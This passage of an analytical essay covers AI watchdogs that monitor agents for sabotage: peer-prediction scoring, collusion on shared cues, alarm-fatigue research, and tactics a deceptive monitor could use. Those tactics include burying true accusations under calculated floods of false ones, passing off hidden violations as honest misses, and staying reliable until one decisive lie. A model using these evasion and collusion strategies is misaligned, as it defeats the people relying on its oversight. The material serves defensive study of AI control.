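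This arrangement keeps training from creating an outside stake. Training rewards the watchdog only when its report had no effect, so it never rewards the watchdog for a shutdown. But it doesn't remove a stake that the watchdog already has. If the company withholds 10% of reports and the watchdog has a stake in its rival's shutdown, a false accusation has a 90% chance of taking effect and only a 10% chance of being penalized. With the figures from the earlier example and no increase in penalties, the watchdog's effective stake is 0.9 × 0.04 ÷ 0.1, or 0.36, and the company needs a cut-off of 0.7. The watchdog's incentive to lie is almost as strong as if the company read every report and investigated 10% of cases.

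The watchdog must also be unable to tell which reports the company will withhold. A cautious company would want to limit the lottery to low-risk jobs, but a watchdog that noticed this could be honest about those and lie about the rest.

If the company withholds reports, it risks leaving a real violation alone. If it withholds 1% of reports across the million jobs, about one of the 100 violations will be among them, and the company would have to investigate 10,000 cases to use all the scores. With 200 investigations, it could withhold only 200 reports, and there would be a 98% chance that none of them concerned a violation, so the watchdog would learn almost entirely from harmless cases.

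The company could withhold strong accusations more often and divide the scores by the chance of withholding, as in Chen and colleagues' rule. Suppose the watchdog rates 100 agents at 50%, and the company withholds five of those reports. It learns more from those five than from hundreds of ordinary cases, but on average it leaves two or three saboteurs running, and the average loss per withheld report is 4.5, compared with 0.5 for a shutdown. It could reduce the danger by suspending all the agents chosen by the lottery, regardless of their reports, while it investigates them. This would mainly disrupt harmless agents, and investigators would have to infer what each agent would have done from its logs and its behaviour in tests. That evidence may not settle an accusation of sabotage that the agent would attempt only when it was free to act.

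## Scoring watchdogs against one another

A company that can't check most of its watchdog's accusations can run two watchdogs on the same logs and compare their reports. If both can tell sabotage from harmless work, they will accuse the same agents more often than by chance, and the company can reward them for this extra agreement. It can then score the watchdogs on every case, whether or not anyone investigates it.

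Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this idea, peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The method turns each person's report into a forecast of what somebody else will report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, 2016).

Suppose that 1% of cases are violations, 100 times the base rate in the million-case example. Two watchdogs each flag 90% of violations and 1% of harmless cases, and they make their mistakes independently. Each then flags 1.89% of all cases, and both flag 0.82%. The second watchdog therefore flags 43% of the cases that the first flags, but only 1.1% of the cases that the first doesn't flag.

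The company therefore treats a flag as a forecast that the partner has a 43% chance of flagging the same case, and silence as a forecast that the chance is 1.1%. It scores each forecast against the partner's actual report, using the Brier penalty. When a watchdog finds a log suspicious, its expected penalty is 0.25 if it flags the case and 0.42 if it stays silent. When the log looks clean, the expected penalty is 0.01 for silence and 0.19 for a false accusation. Honesty has the lower expected penalty in both cases, as long as the partner is honest too. The partner's report can substitute for the truth because the truth influences both reports.

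If the partner never flags anything, the best forecast is the lowest one available, so the watchdog should never flag anything either. Joint silence is therefore also an equilibrium, and it has a lower average penalty than joint honesty, about 0.0001 per case compared with 0.015. Gao and colleagues explain that peer prediction always has such equilibria because a participant gains nothing by reporting what it has seen when the others' reports don't depend on what they have seen.

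### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method also requires the company to know how often violations occur and how accurate its watchdogs are. A simpler method, output agreement, gives a score of 1 when two reports match and 0 when they don't. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states the condition under which this rewards honesty: whatever a reporter sees, its partner must be more likely to see the same thing than anything else. This condition fails when violations are rare. With an honest partner, a watchdog that finds a log suspicious has a 43% chance of a match if it flags the case and a 57% chance if it doesn't. It does better by not flagging, so honesty isn't an equilibrium. Two honest watchdogs score an average of 0.979 per case, while two that never flag anything score 1.000.

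Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to reports with more than two possible answers. The company adds 1 to the watchdog's score if its report matches its partner's report on the same case, and subtracts 1 if it matches the partner's report on a different case, chosen at random. On average, the subtraction cancels the credit for agreement that would arise by chance.

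| What both watchdogs do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement on different cases | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.016 |
| Never flag anything | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Flag every log with an even number of lines | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Honesty is now an equilibrium and scores higher than silence. When its partner is honest, a watchdog scores an average of 0.41 for flagging a suspicious log and −0.41 for hiding it.

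The payment also depends on effort. If one watchdog becomes lazy and catches 50% of violations instead of 90%, its average payment falls from 0.0157 to 0.0086. After about 3,000 cases, this gap would be twice its standard error. In the million-case example, by contrast, 200 investigations were too few to tell a lazy watchdog from a diligent one. Peer prediction therefore has an advantage if the partner is diligent and its mistakes are independent of the other watchdog's.

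In the last row of the table, both watchdogs flag any log with an even number of lines. This cue is unrelated to sabotage, but both watchdogs can see it without effort, and about half of all logs have it. They score about 32 times as high as honest watchdogs. Even two perfect watchdogs, which flagged every violation and nothing else, would score only 0.0198, because violations are too rare to produce much surprising agreement. In this example, flagging by a shared cue scores higher than honest flagging even if the cue occurs in as few as 0.8% of cases.

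Another variant, the peer truth serum, divides the payment for agreement by how often watchdogs make that report, so agreeing on an uncommon report pays more. It has the same weakness, since watchdogs earn 1.42 per case by reporting honestly and 2 by following the even-lines cue.

### Why a better formula can't exclude the cue

Gao and colleagues proved that this weakness isn't specific to one formula. Their example was students who grade each other's essays. A student who doesn't read an essay can still see how long and neat it is and whether it is full of grammatical errors. If all the students grade by neatness, their grades will agree.

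The proof covers every formula that calculates payments from the reports alone, without advance information about how the reports should be distributed. Such a formula pays the same for the same pattern of reports, whatever observation the reports are based on. Suppose honest watchdogs each flag 1.89% of cases and both flag 0.82%, and a cue unrelated to sabotage would lead them to produce the same pattern. If reading a log costs a watchdog 0.005 per case, it earns 0.011 after costs by reporting honestly and 0.016 by following the cue. For every formula of this kind, there are therefore situations in which all the watchdogs would be better off ignoring the logs.

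A company can break the tie by investigating a few reports at random. It could score those reports against the truth and the rest against a partner, or it could use plain spot checks, which pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions the mixed scheme needs at least as many checks as the plain one. These conditions held for every method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the distribution.

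In the watchdog example, suppose that reading a log costs 0.001 and that the company pays for agreement beyond chance with whatever its investigators find. In a checked case, an honest watchdog earns 0.0176 on average, and one that uses the cue earns nothing. With plain spot checks, honesty is worth the effort if the company checks at least 5.7% of cases. In the mixed scheme, the cue still earns 0.5 in every unchecked case, so the company has to check about 97% of cases before joint honesty earns more. The mixed scheme needs more checks because it has to move the whole group away from using the cue while still rewarding its use, whereas plain checks only have to motivate one watchdog at a time, whatever the others do.

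*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replied that this comparison was unfair to peer prediction. Gao and colleagues held the size of the payments fixed, although a company that checks less can compensate by paying more. They also paid for each task separately, whereas a tournament, which pays people according to their rank, often motivates effort at a lower cost. Finally, they assumed that everyone who makes no effort sees the same cue.

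Xu and colleagues proposed measuring a peer-prediction method by the share of tasks that plain spot checks would have to cover to motivate workers equally well. They simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 items. When workers made a moderate effort, several methods did about as well as checking half the items, and simple output agreement did better than checking 60%. Peer prediction did much worse when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on partners who were mostly guessing.

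These results are encouraging about effort, but they don't answer the objection about cues. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, and when they made no effort they guessed independently, so they had no cue to share. The items fell into four categories, the rarest of which made up about 20% of the total, far above 1%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that low-effort signals could still support "a very strong critique" of peer prediction. Their example is people who rate a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is much easier than checking whether the answers are true.

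A design by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, needs fewer checks because it arranges graders in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and each grader below is scored against a grader in the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does the next one, and so on down. A company could investigate one watchdog's reports and score ten others against it without further investigations. However, the top watchdog needs as many investigations as it would alone, and the others learn to copy any of its mistakes that investigators fail to correct.

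### Peer prediction with language models

A yes-or-no flag contains little information, and watchdogs that write out their reasons give the company much more to compare. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several language models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert has read earns

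log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The source is the participant the company is scoring, and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. Every participant takes both roles with every other, and the company adds up the scores. For the two watchdogs, the probability that the target flags a case rises from 1.9% to 43% if the source flags it. A source whose flag the target confirms therefore earns log(0.43 ÷ 0.019), or about 3.1.

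Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium and rewards every participant at least as much as any other equilibrium does. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, that is, they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires large and diverse groups of participants and experts. Even for yes-or-no answers and modest disagreement (both of the theorem's measures of variation set to 1), its formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts to limit the possible gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

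Neither theorem contradicts Gao and colleagues, because each participant in the model has only one private observation and no cue to share with the others. The expert also counts as a player that adjusts its estimates to the participants' behaviour. If it doesn't adjust, the guarantee fails. An expert that keeps the probabilities suited to honest watchdogs pays 3.1 per case to two watchdogs that accuse everyone, compared with 0.02 for honest ones. (This calculation applies the scoring formula to the watchdog example and isn't in the paper.)

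For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in mathematics, science, law and other fields. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters and no special training. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

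Peer prediction also distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones better than judges did when the participants were much larger than the model scoring them. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the scoring model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scoring model can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source reduces its accuracy more noticeably.

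The advantage disappears with a stronger expert. The correlation between peer prediction scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. For judges of the same two sizes, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.24. A company with a fairly strong model it trusts might therefore do better to use it as a judge. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. That may be enough to rank models over thousands of questions, but not to decide whether a single accusation is true.

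The participants answered exam-style questions, and none of the tests resembled a search for rare violations, such as one dangerous case among thousands of harmless ones. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers didn't train participants to collude, but they did vary how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored higher than honesty once half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty mostly continued to score higher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

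### Asking whether two reports share a source

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask the scoring model whether two texts describe the same source, rather than which text is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If a writer distorts or omits what it read, its text has less in common with other texts about the same source, and its score falls.

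Robertson and Koyejo tested this on translations, summaries and peer reviews by about 30 kinds of AI writer, some faithful, some lazy and some manipulative. In translation and summarisation, a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one bad text 70% to 77% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. For peer reviews, the figure was 54%. They then disguised a set of summaries, for example by changing the case of letters or inserting short codes at regular intervals. Their method still ranked 71% to 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% to 67% when the same language model acted as a judge and was given the original text.

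But all four disguises raised the raw scores, because they gave the texts something new in common. The inserted codes work like the even-lines cue. The method's guarantee covers only writers that distort their own material without coordinating, and Robertson and Koyejo didn't test writers that deliberately maximise their overlap. Two watchdogs could increase their overlap by copying as many details as possible, important or not, from a log into their reports.

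*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the second watchdog with repeated runs of the same one. If a second run on the same case gives a different verdict, the watchdog's reward is −1. If the verdict is the same, the company runs the watchdog on fresh cases until that verdict comes up again, and the reward is the number of fresh cases this took, minus 1. The average reward measures how much the watchdog's verdicts reveal about which case it was judging.

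That isn't the same as how much they reveal about sabotage. An honest watchdog in the example earns 0.42 on average if its mistakes vary independently from run to run. One that flags logs with an even number of lines never contradicts itself, so it earns 1, as much as a perfect watchdog. Robertson also shows that the payment becomes extremely noisy for rare events. A perfect watchdog's average payment stays at 1, but the variance is at least 99 when 1% of cases are violations and at least 9,999 when one in 10,000 is. A logarithmic version is much less noisy, but it pays about 12 times as much for flagging logs with an even number of lines as for perfectly detecting violations that occur in 1% of cases.

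In a self-resolving prediction market, forecasters report one after another until the market closes at a random moment, and the market scores earlier forecasts against the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the others' reports, so its forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. This method may help watchdogs combine different pieces of evidence, but if they all expect later watchdogs to follow the same cue, they have a reason to follow it too.

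### Shared mistakes and deliberate collusion

All of these methods work best when the truth is the only reason watchdogs agree, but two copies of one model are so alike that they may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose that when one watchdog falsely accuses a harmless agent, the other makes the same mistake 10% of the time rather than 1%. If 1% of cases are violations, most of the reward for agreement still comes from real violations. If only one case in 10,000 is a violation, the watchdogs get 11 times as much reward from their shared mistakes as from the violations they both catch. Training would then mainly teach them to make the same false accusations.

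Copies also share blind spots, and peer prediction gives a watchdog no reason to report what its partner can't detect. Lehmann's (2025) review of more than 25 such methods, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two people paid for describing a picture in the same words. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't solve this. If only one of the two watchdogs can recognise some subtle kind of sabotage, its partner flags those cases no more often than harmless ones, so the better watchdog loses money whenever it reports one.

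Capable watchdogs may also collude on purpose. They may not need to communicate, because copies of one model that look for the highest-scoring cue may well choose the same one. The company would notice if its watchdogs suddenly flagged half of all cases, but flagging on a cue that occurs in 1.89% of cases would leave the number of flags unchanged and still score 0.037 per case, more than twice the score for honest reporting.

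Investigations can expose a watchdog that follows the cue if violations are common enough. When 1% of cases are violations, about 95 of 200 investigated flags from an honest watchdog are true, compared with two from a watchdog that follows the cue. When only one case in 10,000 is a violation, even an honest watchdog may have no true flags among the 200, so finding none does little to show that a watchdog is following the cue.

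Lehmann points out that methods for scoring respondents against one another assume they don't care what happens to the information they provide. A watchdog that does care can misreport with little effect on its score. If it stays silent to protect one saboteur and its honest partner flags the case, it loses about 2 out of the roughly 15,700 it earns over a million cases when 1% are violations. With an honest partner, a false accusation against an agent that looks harmless lowers the watchdog's average payment by only 0.016, so it would gain from the accusation if it had even a small outside interest in getting the agent shut down.

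### What different models can contribute

The company can pair watchdogs that come from different developers, were trained on different data, and see different evidence. One might read an agent's written reasoning while another sees only its actions. Qiu and colleagues tested mixtures of three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, to check that their method didn't just reward answers for resembling the majority. Small experts still worked well against larger deceptive models.

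Different watchdogs are useful even if the company never rewards them for agreeing. In the million-case example, only 0.9% of a single watchdog's accusations are true. Two watchdogs of the same quality might accuse the same agent as follows.

| Harmless agents accused by one watchdog that the other also accuses | Joint accusations | Share that are true | Violations found by 200 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
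| 1% (independent mistakes) | 181 | 45% | 81 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 7.5% | 15 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 10,080 or more | 0.8% to 0.9% | Fewer than 2 |

If the watchdogs' mistakes are independent, the company can investigate every joint accusation and find 81 of the 100 violations, instead of about two. Even a modest overlap between their mistakes removes most of this gain. The company should also investigate some accusations that only one watchdog makes. Otherwise, an ill-intentioned watchdog could protect a saboteur by staying silent, and violations that only one watchdog can recognise would never be found.

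Diversity does less to prevent deliberate collusion. Models from different developers may make different mistakes about sabotage, but they can all count the lines in a log and use the count to coordinate their reports. Gao and colleagues note that people who see the same description of an item can produce a shared cue that looks like noise by feeding the description into a hash function, which turns any text into an apparently random number. The company could give each watchdog a different part of the log or reword it, but any part that two watchdogs both need to see could supply a cue, and watchdogs that see less of the log miss more violations. Diversity can still make collusion less likely if the watchdogs have different aims or can't predict which cue the others would choose. A company would have to test for that, since colluding watchdogs would agree with each other just as honest ones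 do.

### Limited evidence from people

Experiments with people don't settle whether these methods produce honest reports. Gao and colleagues cite three in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. Lehmann judged the evidence as a whole to be "limited and generally weak" and advised against using the methods in science, policy or business yet. He attributed this mainly to the methods' complexity, since incentives can't work on people who don't understand how their reports affect their pay.

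The most promising results come from simple methods that score people against a group's combined forecast. Lehmann reports that one of them improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another study, 1,284 people made ten forecasts each, and those who earned money for predicting the forecasts of a separate panel were more accurate than those who were only asked for their opinion. However, participants may have treated the panel as a source of truth because its members had excellent forecasting records, and a company whose watchdogs score one another has no such panel.

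The formula's complexity may matter less for AI systems, because training can change a watchdog's behaviour even if it doesn't understand the formula. But a watchdog that does understand it can work out that following a shared cue scores better than reporting honestly, which many of the people in these experiments may never have realised.

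## How repeated false alarms weaken the response

Scoring every accusation accurately is of little use if nobody investigates the accusations. People who have dealt with thousands of false alarms may stop investigating, and a watchdog can deliberately raise false alarms so that people ignore it.

False alarms can make people respond to an alarm later or not at all, and can also make them stop believing that all is well when no alarm sounds. Alarm researchers use "compliance" for responding to alarms and "reliance" for trusting silence. A company's staff may then leave accusations uninvestigated and spend time checking jobs that the watchdog passed as harmless, which very rarely contain a violation.

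### Experiments on alarms and silence

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) measured both habits. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching for failures on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that announced every failure and nothing else. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were therefore right in 60% of trials.

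Students with the perfect aid responded to true alarms in 0.41 seconds, and those whose aid missed failures responded in 0.37. Those whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid took to notice the same failures. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge. Similarly, a resident of Carnation, a town whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that she would now wait and find out whether an alarm was real. If a coding agent needs only minutes to weaken a safety test, such a delay could do as much damage as ignoring the accusation.

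False alarms also made the students trust silence less, even though the aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect. These students steered worse than those with the perfect aid even when no alarm had sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced trust in silence but not in alarms. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, and may come to see the whole system as unreliable. With only about eight students in each group, the experiment was too small to measure these effects precisely.

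A much larger experiment found the first effect but not the second. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play ten rounds of a game about extreme weather. In each round, players saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how much of their 500 points they would pay for protection. For the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts, another forecasts that led to many false alarms, and a third forecasts that led to many misses. In the last round, everyone received an accurate forecast.

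| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

A history of false alarms lowered the offer after a warning by about 8% and had no effect on how players treated silence. The gauge experiment's different result may be due to its task, since students could act on a vague distrust by glancing at a gauge at any moment, whereas the players had only a stated probability to go on. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), pilots who received more false alerts also complied less, but they did better at their other task, so they don't seem to have kept checking during silence. The evidence that false alarms weaken the response to alarms is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they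 damage trust in silence.

In the weather game, the loss of trust from false alarms did not fade. False alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offer about as much as those in rounds seven to nine. Recent misses, however, mattered more than early ones. If a company replaces a poor watchdog with a good one, its investigators may still be slow to respond.

### When ignoring alarms is sensible

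People may ignore alarms because they have worked out that most of them are false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students inspect the output of a simulated chemical plant. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, so 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. The students could not check an alarm. By the second block of 100 decisions, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when at least 70% were true.

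Individual students differed widely, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so those who ignored every alarm when only 10% or 30% were true were playing the game well. The same behaviour would be a mistake for a company that loses nine times as much from ignoring a true accusation as from acting on a false one. If 30% of accusations are true and acting on a false one loses the company one unit, it loses 2.7 units on average by ignoring an accusation and 0.7 by acting on it.

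The alarm was equally good in every group, and students ignored it because faults were rare. A watchdog looking for one violation in 10,000 jobs is in the same position, so people could respond to it less even without fatigue or annoyance.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check whether an alarm was true before responding, and far fewer alarms went unanswered. Making the check more laborious in a third experiment did not change this, but giving participants an additional task in a fourth did. A company's investigators can also check accusations, but investigating sabotage may take days, and they have thousands of accusations to get through.

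Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn that suggests a gentler decline. Participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. When the advice included nine additional false alarms, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were wrong, participants followed it only moderately less often.

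### Air traffic and tornadoes

Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to find. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more alerts, respond later to true ones or let aircraft come too close more often.

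The likely reason is that controllers had their own radar screens and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could judge for themselves whether each alert was right, as could the participants in Manzey and colleagues' later experiments. A company that receives a watchdog's accusation about an agent's hidden plan usually can't check it independently.

False alerts can also be far more common than in that sample. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% of such conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false. Only 0.9% of accusations are true in the million-case example, which is close to the share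 of true alerts in that airspace. Controllers' steady response when about half of all alerts were true is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond when so few are true.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12–29% higher than expected and injuries 14–32% higher. The study did not observe whether people took shelter, so it doesn't show whether false alarms made them less likely to do so.

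Two studies that surveyed people about their behaviour disagree. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in the southeastern states. In their data, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. They drew on four surveys with 4,162 respondents, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

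All of these studies compare places, and places with many false warnings differ in other ways. Their residents may be poorer, or more used to storms. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran their experiment partly to avoid this problem. The small effect they found would be hard to detect in a survey.

Residents also don't know how many warnings are false. Trainor and colleagues found that about 65% of the people they interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a scale of ten, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. These estimates did not predict whether people took shelter. The researchers urged caution about their result, partly because it is unclear how a rate that people misjudge could influence them. The weather service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning proved false.

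A company's staff are in a similar position. They never find out whether most accusations were true, so their trust depends on what they assume about those accusations. Suppose they investigate 2% of accusations and come to regard every unconfirmed one as a false alarm. A watchdog that was always right would then seem to be right 2% of the time. A company can avoid this by judging its watchdog only on investigated accusations and telling staff how many were investigated.

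### Flooding people with false alarms

A watchdog that wants a saboteur to succeed could keep quiet, but it then risks the penalty for a miss. It can instead report the sabotage and make sure that nobody listens. Suppose the company investigates a watchdog's accusations only while at least 5% of them are true, which makes sense if stopping a violation is worth 20 times as much as an investigation costs. To have *T* true accusations ignored when the minimum share is *s*, the watchdog needs more than

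T × (1 − s) ÷ s

false ones. For nine true accusations and a minimum of 5%, that is 9 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 171. With 172 false accusations, nine out of 181 are true, or 4.97%.

| Minimum share of true accusations | False accusations needed to bury nine true ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 9 |
| 10% | More than 81 |
| 5% | More than 171 |
| 1% | More than 891 |

The watchdog in the million-case example doesn't need to flood anyone with false accusations, because honest mistakes already keep its share of true accusations at 0.9%. A watchdog that could be much more accurate would have to add false accusations deliberately. Suppose it can find 90 violations with only 90 false alarms. To bring its share of true accusations below 5%, it has to add more than 1,620 false ones. This raises its false alarm rate from 0.009% to about 0.17%, still a sixth of the rate in the original example, so anyone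 who looked only at the false alarm rate would consider it an excellent watchdog.

After repeated false alarms, the company may still have plenty of investigators but decide that the accusations aren't worth their time. This differs from overwhelming the company's capacity to investigate, as a watchdog could do under a system that punishes only misses. Here the watchdog makes its reports uninformative on purpose, unlike Takáts's banks, which report everything only to avoid fines.

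If the company then stops investigating altogether, it can't learn whether the watchdog has improved. The share of true accusations on record stays at 4.97%, however accurate the later ones are. A watchdog could therefore send false accusations until the company gives up, then report real sabotage without sending any more false ones.

People may be harder to manipulate than a strict 5% rule. In the chemical plant experiment, students still responded to about 16% of alarms when only 10% were true. If investigators took up 16% of accusations at random, the chance that they would miss all nine true ones is 0.84⁹, or about 21%. The students earned fewer points than they could have, but their inconsistency would have protected them against deliberate flooding. A company can't count on this, because almost half of the students with mostly unreliable alarms ignored nearly all of them, and the person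 handling the accusations may do the same.

### Being reliable until it matters

An ill-intentioned watchdog can also do the opposite and earn as much trust as possible. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this strategy. A decision maker repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposed ones, and some decisions matter more than others. An enemy gives accurate advice while little is at stake, which makes the decision maker more inclined to believe it, and lies when a decision is important enough. After that, the decision maker knows it is an enemy and never trusts it again.

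Whether a lie is worthwhile for a watchdog depends on how much it stands to lose. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 a month to the watchdog, and each month there is a 95% chance that the arrangement will continue. Its future as a trusted watchdog is then worth 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. If the company is certain to discover a lie, lying benefits the watchdog only if it gains more than 19. If the company has only a 2% chance of discovering the lie, the expected loss is 2% of 19, so any gain above 0.38 is enough.

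A clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its watchdog is ill-intentioned, and that such a watchdog would lie in one case in five. If the company investigates ten cases and finds no lies, its estimate falls to about 1.2%. But if an ill-intentioned watchdog would lie only in one particular case, and the ten cases don't include it, the estimate should have stayed at 10%. If the watchdog can tell important cases from unimportant ones, the company can't learn from the unimportant ones how it will behave in an important one.

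In Sobel's model, an enemy can deceive only once because any wrong advice must be a lie. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended his model in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) to people who know something about a company's shares but are sometimes honestly mistaken. When such a person's forecast proves wrong, investors can't tell whether it was a lie. Their trust falls but doesn't disappear, and the forecaster can restore it with accurate forecasts and deceive them again.

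A watchdog can also pass off violations it deliberately hides as honest misses. Suppose an honest watchdog reports 90% of violations, and an ill-intentioned one finds just as many but hides a tenth of them, so it reports 81%. The company again starts with a 10% suspicion. If it discovers one miss, an ill-intentioned watchdog was 1.9 times as likely to produce it (19% against 10%), so the suspicion rises to about 17%. Six violations that the watchdog does report bring it back to 10%. On average, the company would need to learn of about 60 violations, reported or missed, before an ill-intentioned watchdog looked as likely as an honest one, but random investigations in the million-case example find about two.

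A watchdog AI can flood a company with false alarms until the company ignores it, or it can build a good record and use that trust to get away with a single deception. The two strategies need opposite levels of trust, so a defence against one can help the other. Ignoring watchdogs with poor records lets flooding succeed. If the company saves effort by checking watchdogs with good records less often, a single deception is less likely to be caught.

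### A record for each watchdog

If each watchdog has a separate record, one that floods the company with false accusations lowers only its own share of true accusations and doesn't discredit the others. Suppose instead that ten watchdogs share a record, and nine of them each make 20 true and 20 false accusations. The tenth can bring the shared record below 5% true by making 3,241 false accusations, and the company would then ignore all ten. If several watchdogs are copies of one model, the company should also examine their records together, since a lie by one copy is evidence about the rest.

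But keeping a separate record for each watchdog doesn't stop one from hiding its true accusations among many false ones. The company ignores that watchdog, as the watchdog intended, and discovers the sabotage only if another watchdog reports it.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of accusation can even make flooding easier. Suppose a watchdog makes 1,000 accusations about ordinary misconduct, half of them true, and 181 about sabotage of safety tests, nine of them true. Overall, 43% of its accusations are true, so a company that keeps a single record investigates them all. If the company keeps separate records instead, it sees that less than 5% of the sabotage accusations are true and ignores them, although they matter most.

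The record gives no advance protection against a watchdog that is waiting to deceive once. A good record may even do harm, because people defer to reliable alarms. In the chemical plant experiment, students responded to almost every alarm when 90% were true. The company would presumably be just as willing to believe the watchdog when it said that an agent was harmless.

### Ranking accusations

The company can ask the watchdog to rank its accusations, then investigate them from the top, whatever share of the list is true. An honest but overcautious watchdog then does no damage by adding 172 weak suspicions at the bottom. A ranking is also harder to inflate than labels, because only one accusation can come first, while a watchdog can mark all of them as critical, as bug hunters do.

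The weather game suggests that people can use stated probabilities even after losing some trust. As the forecast probability rose, players who had seen false alarms raised their offers about as much as players who had seen accurate forecasts. The stated probability affected their offers more than the accuracy of past forecasts did.

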